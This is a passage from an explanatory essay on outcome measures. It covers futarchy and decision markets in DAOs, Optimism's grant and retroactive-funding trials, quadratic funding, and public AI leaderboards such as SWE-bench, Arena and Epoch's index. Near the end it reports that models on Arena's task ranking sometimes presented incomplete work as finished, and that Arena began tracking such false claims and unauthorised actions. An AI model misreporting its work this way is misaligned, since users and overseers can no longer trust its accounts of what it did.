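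Representatives could also revise the measure. Supporters of a change would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new definition would get right and the old one wrong, and opponents would do the reverse. To stop bad policies in the meantime, Hanson proposes a second market where traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it in a year. In the childcare example, traders who expected representatives to start counting unpaid care could bet against the subsidy in this market, and a clear result against the subsidy would veto it.

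The veto would catch mistakes that representatives were likely to recognise and correct within the year, but not harm that took ten years to appear or that most voters didn't mind. Traders would be predicting what politicians will put in the definition, which is closer to welfare than a fixed formula is, but not the same thing. Hanson concedes that the veto might give more power to representatives who privately know which changes are coming.

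### Futarchy in use

No country has adopted futarchy. Most of its users are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that control a shared fund through rules written in software. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) divides their experiments into those that aim to raise a token's price and those that aim to raise some other measure.

MetaDAO, which began in November 2023, uses the price of a token as its measure of success. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that spends too much on rewards for its users. A proposal to cut the rewards by 70 per cent passes if the token's average price is higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market by a threshold of 3 per cent. If the average is $1.00 in the "fail" market, the cut passes at $1.04 in the "pass" market but not at $1.02. Nobody has to measure welfare later, because traders end up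 with ordinary tokens or money. But Blockworks says the method seems useful only for decisions big enough to move the price.

*DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) considers this kind of voting well suited to MetaDAO, whose main aim is to increase the value of its token. The measure is therefore very close to the organisation's goal. The same measure would work much worse for a body that also served people who held no tokens, because the market could approve a change that earned investors $5 million and cost customers $8 million.

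The use of decision markets has grown quickly. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts eight futarchy projects at the end of 2025, up from two a quarter earlier, with tokens worth $219 million in total. By October 2026 decision markets governed $50.5 million in 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that investors have also put more than $13 million into MetaDAO in funding rounds that its own markets approved. These figures show that people are willing to use decision markets, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the decisions, because nobody sees what a token would have been worth if the market had decided the other way.

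In March 2025, Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain for cheaper transactions, ran a trial comparing a decision market with its Grants Council, a committee that awards grants. Each chose five of the same 22 projects, and each winner would get 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The measure of success was growth over 84 days in total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people have deposited in a project's software. Forecasters bet with play money, and Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 of them remained after 4,122 suspected bots were removed.

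The market and the committee chose two of the same projects. The market's five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the committee's, mostly because of one project that had missed the committee's top five by one point. The market chose the two best performers, but also the worst. Its forecasts for its five projects totalled about $239 million, while a commenter on the findings put their actual gain at about $31 million. The project it ranked highest, with a forecast of $59 million, stayed at zero.

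Optimism suggests that forecasters exaggerated because they were betting play money and had nothing to lose, and because a high forecast could win a project its grant. Servan-Schreiber, who has run prediction markets for 25 years, says one of his experiments disproved the idea that such markets need real money. But a project's supporters had a reason to exaggerate that ordinary forecasters don't have. Hanson expects other traders to correct such people because they can profit by betting against them, but traders in this trial could make little profit.

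The comparison has other weaknesses. Members of the committee complained that Optimism had given them a list of names without the projects' plans, and *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* includes an objection that the trial made the committee act as a trader. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to use its normal process. TVL was also a noisy measure, because a project's TVL goes up when the assets already deposited in it rise in price.

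The contest also departed from Hanson's rule, which compares the expected score with and without a policy. Its market ranked projects only by their expected growth with a grant. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million with the grant and $39 million without it, while another would grow by $10 million with it and not at all without it. The contest would fund the first, although the grant would add ten times as much growth to the second. *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to separate the effect of the grants from growth that would have happened anyway by comparing projects just above and below the cut-off, in fifth and sixth place, which both had forecasts of $41.2 million.

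The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, ran a similar trial that year to award two grants of $450,000 each. Geer (2025) calls the trial successful, but reports that insiders had more influence than expected and that many people found TVL too hard to forecast. Forecasters in both trials bet on a measure they had not chosen. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may choose the values behind such a decision even if members approve it in a routine vote. If so, the members' vote on values, which is the democratic half of futarchy, would be largely a formality.

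### Optimism pays for past results

Optimism has also tried retroactive funding, which avoids forecasting by rewarding projects that have already been useful, on the theory that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. The voters, called badgeholders, are members chosen to represent the community.

| Round | What badgeholders voted on | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, 2023 | Payments to about 200 projects | Everyone used a different method |
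| Round 3, 2023 | Payments to more than 600 projects | Too many projects to judge |
| Round 4, 2024 | The importance of 16 metrics | Metrics missed quality and miscounted users |
| Round 5, 2024 | Payments to 20–30 projects in one category | Payments were too equal |
| Season 7, 2025 | Competing scoring algorithms | Too abstract |

Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reports that projects in Round 3 described their own results in ways that nobody could compare. Projects needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders to be paid, so borderline projects campaigned for votes. Good projects with little reputation were hard to tell from weak ones. Human judgement was a broad measure in principle, but voters had 600 projects to review and relied on names they knew.

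In Round 4 of Optimism's Retro Funding, badgeholders voted on metrics, such as transaction fees and the number of users, and a formula turned their votes into payments. Voting took an average of 2 hours instead of 16. *Retro Funding 4* reports that 71 per cent of surveyed badgeholders thought the metrics more accurate than reviewing projects one by one. The survey measured the voters' confidence, but Optimism had no audit measure of how useful the projects were.

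Ten of the 16 metrics relied on a model meant to distinguish real people from bots. Some voters said it excluded genuine users, and others said it let bots through. It also penalised apps that gave each user a new account, because such accounts have no history and look like bots. In *Retro Funding 4: Voting Rationale Thread*, one voter pointed out that rewards encourage people to keep opening new accounts, and preferred to count transaction fees because they seemed harder to fake. Joan, in *Joan's RPGF4 Reflections*, calls fees a clean measure because they help keep Optimism going even if the software that generates them does nothing else of value. Fees are therefore a good measure of income, which is one of Optimism's goals, but may be a poor measure of how useful the software is.

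A bonus for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, was popular but hard to check. It appeared on 80 per cent of ballots, and 94 projects qualified for it. Optimism had checked for a licence in each project's public folder, which was easy but didn't establish that people could reuse the software. An audit found 20 problems among the qualifying projects, including 13 projects with files under conflicting licences and two that had not published all their code. Some of these were probably mistakes rather than gaming.

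Round 5 returned to human judgement, with voters grouped by expertise, and produced the most equal payments of any round. The lowest-ranked project got 37,000 OP, more than what 70 per cent of projects had received in Round 4, according to Open Source Observer. Many voters wanted to give every project something and hesitated to give any project a very large share.

The rule for combining votes strengthened this tendency. Optimism paid projects the average of the votes in Round 2 and used versions of the median after that. If 19 voters give a project 1 per cent of the money and a friend of its founder gives it 39 per cent, the average is 2.9 per cent but the median is still 1 per cent. The median therefore limits the influence of a few biased voters, but also that of a few experts who recognise an outstanding project. *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* examined the rules up to Round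 4 and found that voters could still gain by misreporting their preferences.

Nearly equal payments also gave teams a reason to split their work. Open Source Observer roughly estimated that a small project might get 1 to 2 per cent of the money and a large one 3 to 5 per cent, so a large team that entered its work as five small projects could expect 5 to 10 per cent. Using human judges didn't remove the incentive to game the system, because teams could see how the judges tended to behave.

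In 2025 Optimism asked its members to choose between scoring algorithms that favoured different kinds of projects, such as fast-growing or steady ones. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that many members looked up how their favourite projects would do under each algorithm and voted accordingly, so a vote that was supposed to be about values became another vote on projects. Optimism then dropped the vote and left the algorithms to Open Source Observer, with oversight from the Optimism Foundation. Developers liked the regular monthly payments and found scores based on data more credible.

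There is little evidence that retroactive funding works. Open Source Observer wrote after five rounds that it didn't yet have data showing better results than other kinds of funding. In the first half of 2025, total value locked (TVL) in the projects that had applied rose by 21 per cent, but without the two largest gainers, TVL in the funded projects fell by $235 million. Many projects also had other grants at the same time. Most of the reward was for work developers had already done, so good results can't show that the hope of being paid made them work harder.

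Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) announced a pause of at least 12 months in retroactive funding and a plan to reallocate some or all of the roughly 775 million OP set aside for it. Optimism attributes the pause to a new focus on business customers, so the pause is poor evidence that either the judges or the metrics had failed.

### Quadratic funding and fake identities

Quadratic funding treats the number of donors to a project as a sign of its public value. A sponsor tops up each project's donations until the total equals the square of the sum of the donations' square roots, or a share of that if money is short. This amplifies small contributions, as Briman (2025) notes in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*. One donor who gives $100 produces a total of $100, but a hundred donors who give $1 each produce $10,000. However, one person with a hundred fake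 accounts can also give $1 from each and attract $9,900 of the sponsor's money. The formula therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart, and Optimism's trouble with bots suggests how hard that is. A stricter identity check would stop more fraud but exclude more genuine donors.

### Settling a bet and guiding a jury

A measure that settles a bet has to be precise enough for strangers with money at stake to accept the result. For its 2025 trial, Optimism used the change, in dollars, in the seven-day average of TVL on 11 named networks between two dates, as reported by one data provider. Even so, some people seem to have confused deposits in Rocket Pool, the favourite that stayed at zero, with deposits of the token it issues, which other projects can hold. The precise definition also excluded anything useful Rocket Pool did elsewhere.

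A jury can treat the same figure as evidence and ignore it when it is misleading. Open Source Observer concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging how much more. It also concluded that data cover countable things well but miss quality. It recommended calculating initial payments from metrics and having experts adjust them. A measure used this way can be rougher than one that settles a bet, provided the experts know its faults and are impartial.

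Organisers can combine the two by letting people bet on what a jury will decide. The verdict is definite even if the jurors' standard is vague. Filecoin, a data-storage network, tried this with markets on which projects would land in the top and bottom tenths of a retroactive funding round, as *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes. In a small charity experiment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, investors backed 18 projects, hoping to sell the credit for any successes to grantmakers, and five judges later decided what each project was worth.

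Hanson mentions Peter McCluskey's suggestion for applying this to national welfare. Anyone could propose a formula for welfare, and a jury or legislature would later judge a random sample of choices between possible national outcomes. The government would use the formula that traders expected to conflict least often with those judgements. Traders would have a reason to look for a formula's flaws before it did any damage, but only for flaws the jury would notice. The jury would have to judge without seeing the market's prices, since traders would otherwise be betting on how closely the jury followed those prices.

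## Public rankings of AI models

Buyers, investors and researchers use public rankings to compare AI models. Some rankings are based on tests with fixed answers, some on votes from a crowd, and some on an index that combines many tests. Developers train their next models with the results in mind, so a popular ranking becomes a target for dozens of companies at once.

### Fixed tests and leaked answers

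A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, has 2,294 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes the project's own tests. This is a narrow measure that anyone can rerun and check. But the problems and their solutions are on the web, and developers train models on much of the web, so a model may have seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 per cent of the problems and can solve half of the rest unaided. It scores 70 per cent, although it would score only 50 per cent without the memorised answers if it can also solve half of those problems unaided.

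A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions, by training on similar ones or by releasing whichever version scores best. The score then rises more than the model's general ability does.

Some benchmarks are also faulty. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that people had already checked. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

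The auditors checked only problems that a model had struggled with, so the share of faulty problems is probably lower in the whole set than in their sample. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of all 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and leading models were already near 80. A model close to that limit could improve mainly by memorizing what the faulty tests accept.

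It is harder to measure how much contamination raises scores. SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit contamination, uses code that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

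Unpublished questions are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults like those OpenAI found. Developers can also still train on similar questions.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The measure is fuzzy because visitors decide for themselves what "better" means. They also keep bringing new requests.

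A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes, assuming that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead only 51 per cent.

Voters also respond to presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to this calculation to separate their effects from the models' scores. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

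The adjustment treats padding and useful detail the same way, although, as Li and colleagues admit, an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. The adjustment also removes only the influences that somebody has thought to look for. Arena later studied emotional language, which newer models seemed to use more. In 2026 it found that votes cast during ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

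### The dispute over private testing

The strongest criticism of Arena came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Using records of 2 million votes, they found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

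Part of the advantage is luck, as with the entrance exam that selects lucky candidates. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

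More votes reduce the effect of luck. Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger figures from their simulation, but the figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed.

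New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Arena thinks private testing is good because it helps developers find their best model, but it finds the one voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or useful. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

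Developers also got very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. In their experiment, increasing Arena data from zero to 70 per cent of the training mixture raised a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and is judged by a language model. The experiment therefore shows that developers can tune a model to the kind of request people make on Arena, but it doesn't measure how many points they would gain from human voters.

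Arena has since adopted some of Singh and colleagues' proposals. The right-hand column comes from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026:

| Proposal in 2025 | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers get the results of unreleased versions privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
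| Show models to voters in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| Remove equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| List every model removed | A public list of models retired from voting |

A developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes on models that appear often. This corrects the scores for unequal exposure, but a developer whose models appear more often can still collect more data.

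Outsiders could try to rig the votes too. In an offline simulation, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could alter a ranking with no defences. Arena added a filter in September 2025 that removes people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### A crowd's taste is predictable

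A machine can learn what Arena's voters reward, even though nobody can write it down. Arena has trained a reward model on millions of votes, and this reward model can rank a new AI model in under an hour. For models released after April 2026, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes.

Arena suggests using these automatic scores to shortlist models before a live test. If developers could screen thousands of versions this way, they would have much less need for private testing on real voters. The correlation might not hold under such heavy selection, because Arena measured it on models that nobody had selected with this reward model. When Gao and colleagues optimised answers against a reward model, its scores kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Although individual votes seem fuzzy to a person reading them, developers can get a fairly clear target from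 many votes together.

Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. LMArena announced in *New Product* that it would sell evaluations to AI developers, among others. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep the companies it ranks happy, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

### Merging many tests into one index

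According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the research group's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, which gives it much wider coverage than any single one. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a simple average wouldn't work. Epoch instead uses a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help put all three tests on the same scale.

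Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

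The index still works when the best models score nearly full marks on older tests, because newer tests can separate them. To limit the effect of developers reporting only their best results, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other scores from independent rankings.

Wide coverage also limits the damage from one contaminated test. Suppose a model with a true capability of 150 takes five tests, each with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. It should score 50 per cent on each. If leaked answers raise one score to 80 per cent, the model's estimated capability rises by only two or three points. If tuning raises all five scores to 80 per cent, averaging gives no protection and the estimate rises by about 14 points.

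Epoch acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones. This optimisation would not change the ranking if it raised every model's scores equally, but the index would exaggerate progress if the optimisation increased from year to year.

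Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. A general ability could produce this agreement, but so could developers tuning their models to all the well-known tests. Despite its wide coverage, the index doesn't measure what voters prefer, because its formula needs results between 0 and 1 and so leaves out Arena-style scores.

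### Measuring models on people's own work

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking that comes closer to what buyers want to know. People bring their own work, such as debugging a program or researching a market, and Arena assigns them a model at random, so a model can't do well merely because its users bring easier tasks. In one week people gave these models 160,480 tasks. The first version averaged five signals, including whether users marked a task as successful, whether they praised or complained about the work, and how well the model recovered from errors.

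Thousands of people's unfinished work is harder to prepare for than a fixed test, but the measure still had mistakes, even though it was close to the goal. One signal measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90 per cent, while one that made one mistake and didn't fix it would score zero. A model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed this signal in September 2026 and a similar one, for recovery from command-line errors, in October.

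Users can also approve work that is worse than it looks. Arena found that models occasionally presented incomplete work as finished, which would count as a success if the user didn't notice. In October it added an Alignment Index that tracks these false claims, actions the user hadn't authorised, and misattributed statements. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. Rankings of this kind don't measure whether the work held up a month later.

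### Better tests or moving goalposts

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that leading models score too high for the test to separate them. Researchers then replace the benchmark with a harder one, which fits Neth's advice to look for a better proxy once the old one stops working. Replacing a saturated benchmark need not mean that the models lack the skill it tested.

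The complaint is that sceptics use new tests to avoid admitting they were wrong. If someone says only a machine with real understanding could pass a test, then decides after a machine passes that the test never required understanding, no result could change their mind.

This complaint can be made against Landgrebe and Smith. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and predict that models will fail tests that use constantly renewed questions and resist optimisation. But they are also confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliable performance in new conditions without becoming a target itself. They can therefore count a failure as evidence against the models and always attribute a success to optimisation. They concede, however, that faulty benchmarks are not evidence for their thesis.

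Replacing a benchmark is easier to defend when the reason doesn't depend on which models score well on it. OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified meet that standard, since other researchers can check whether the benchmark's tests reject correct programs. But OpenAI also competes on these scores, and a developer could easily find faults only in the benchmarks where its rivals are ahead. Announcing the criteria for retiring a benchmark in advance would make such selective criticism harder.

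It also helps to run the old and new tests on the same models. When Arena redefined its two signals, it promised to recalculate past scores by the new method so that people could see which models had moved because of the change. Epoch's index keeps old benchmarks when it adds harder ones, so a model's good results on the old tests still count.
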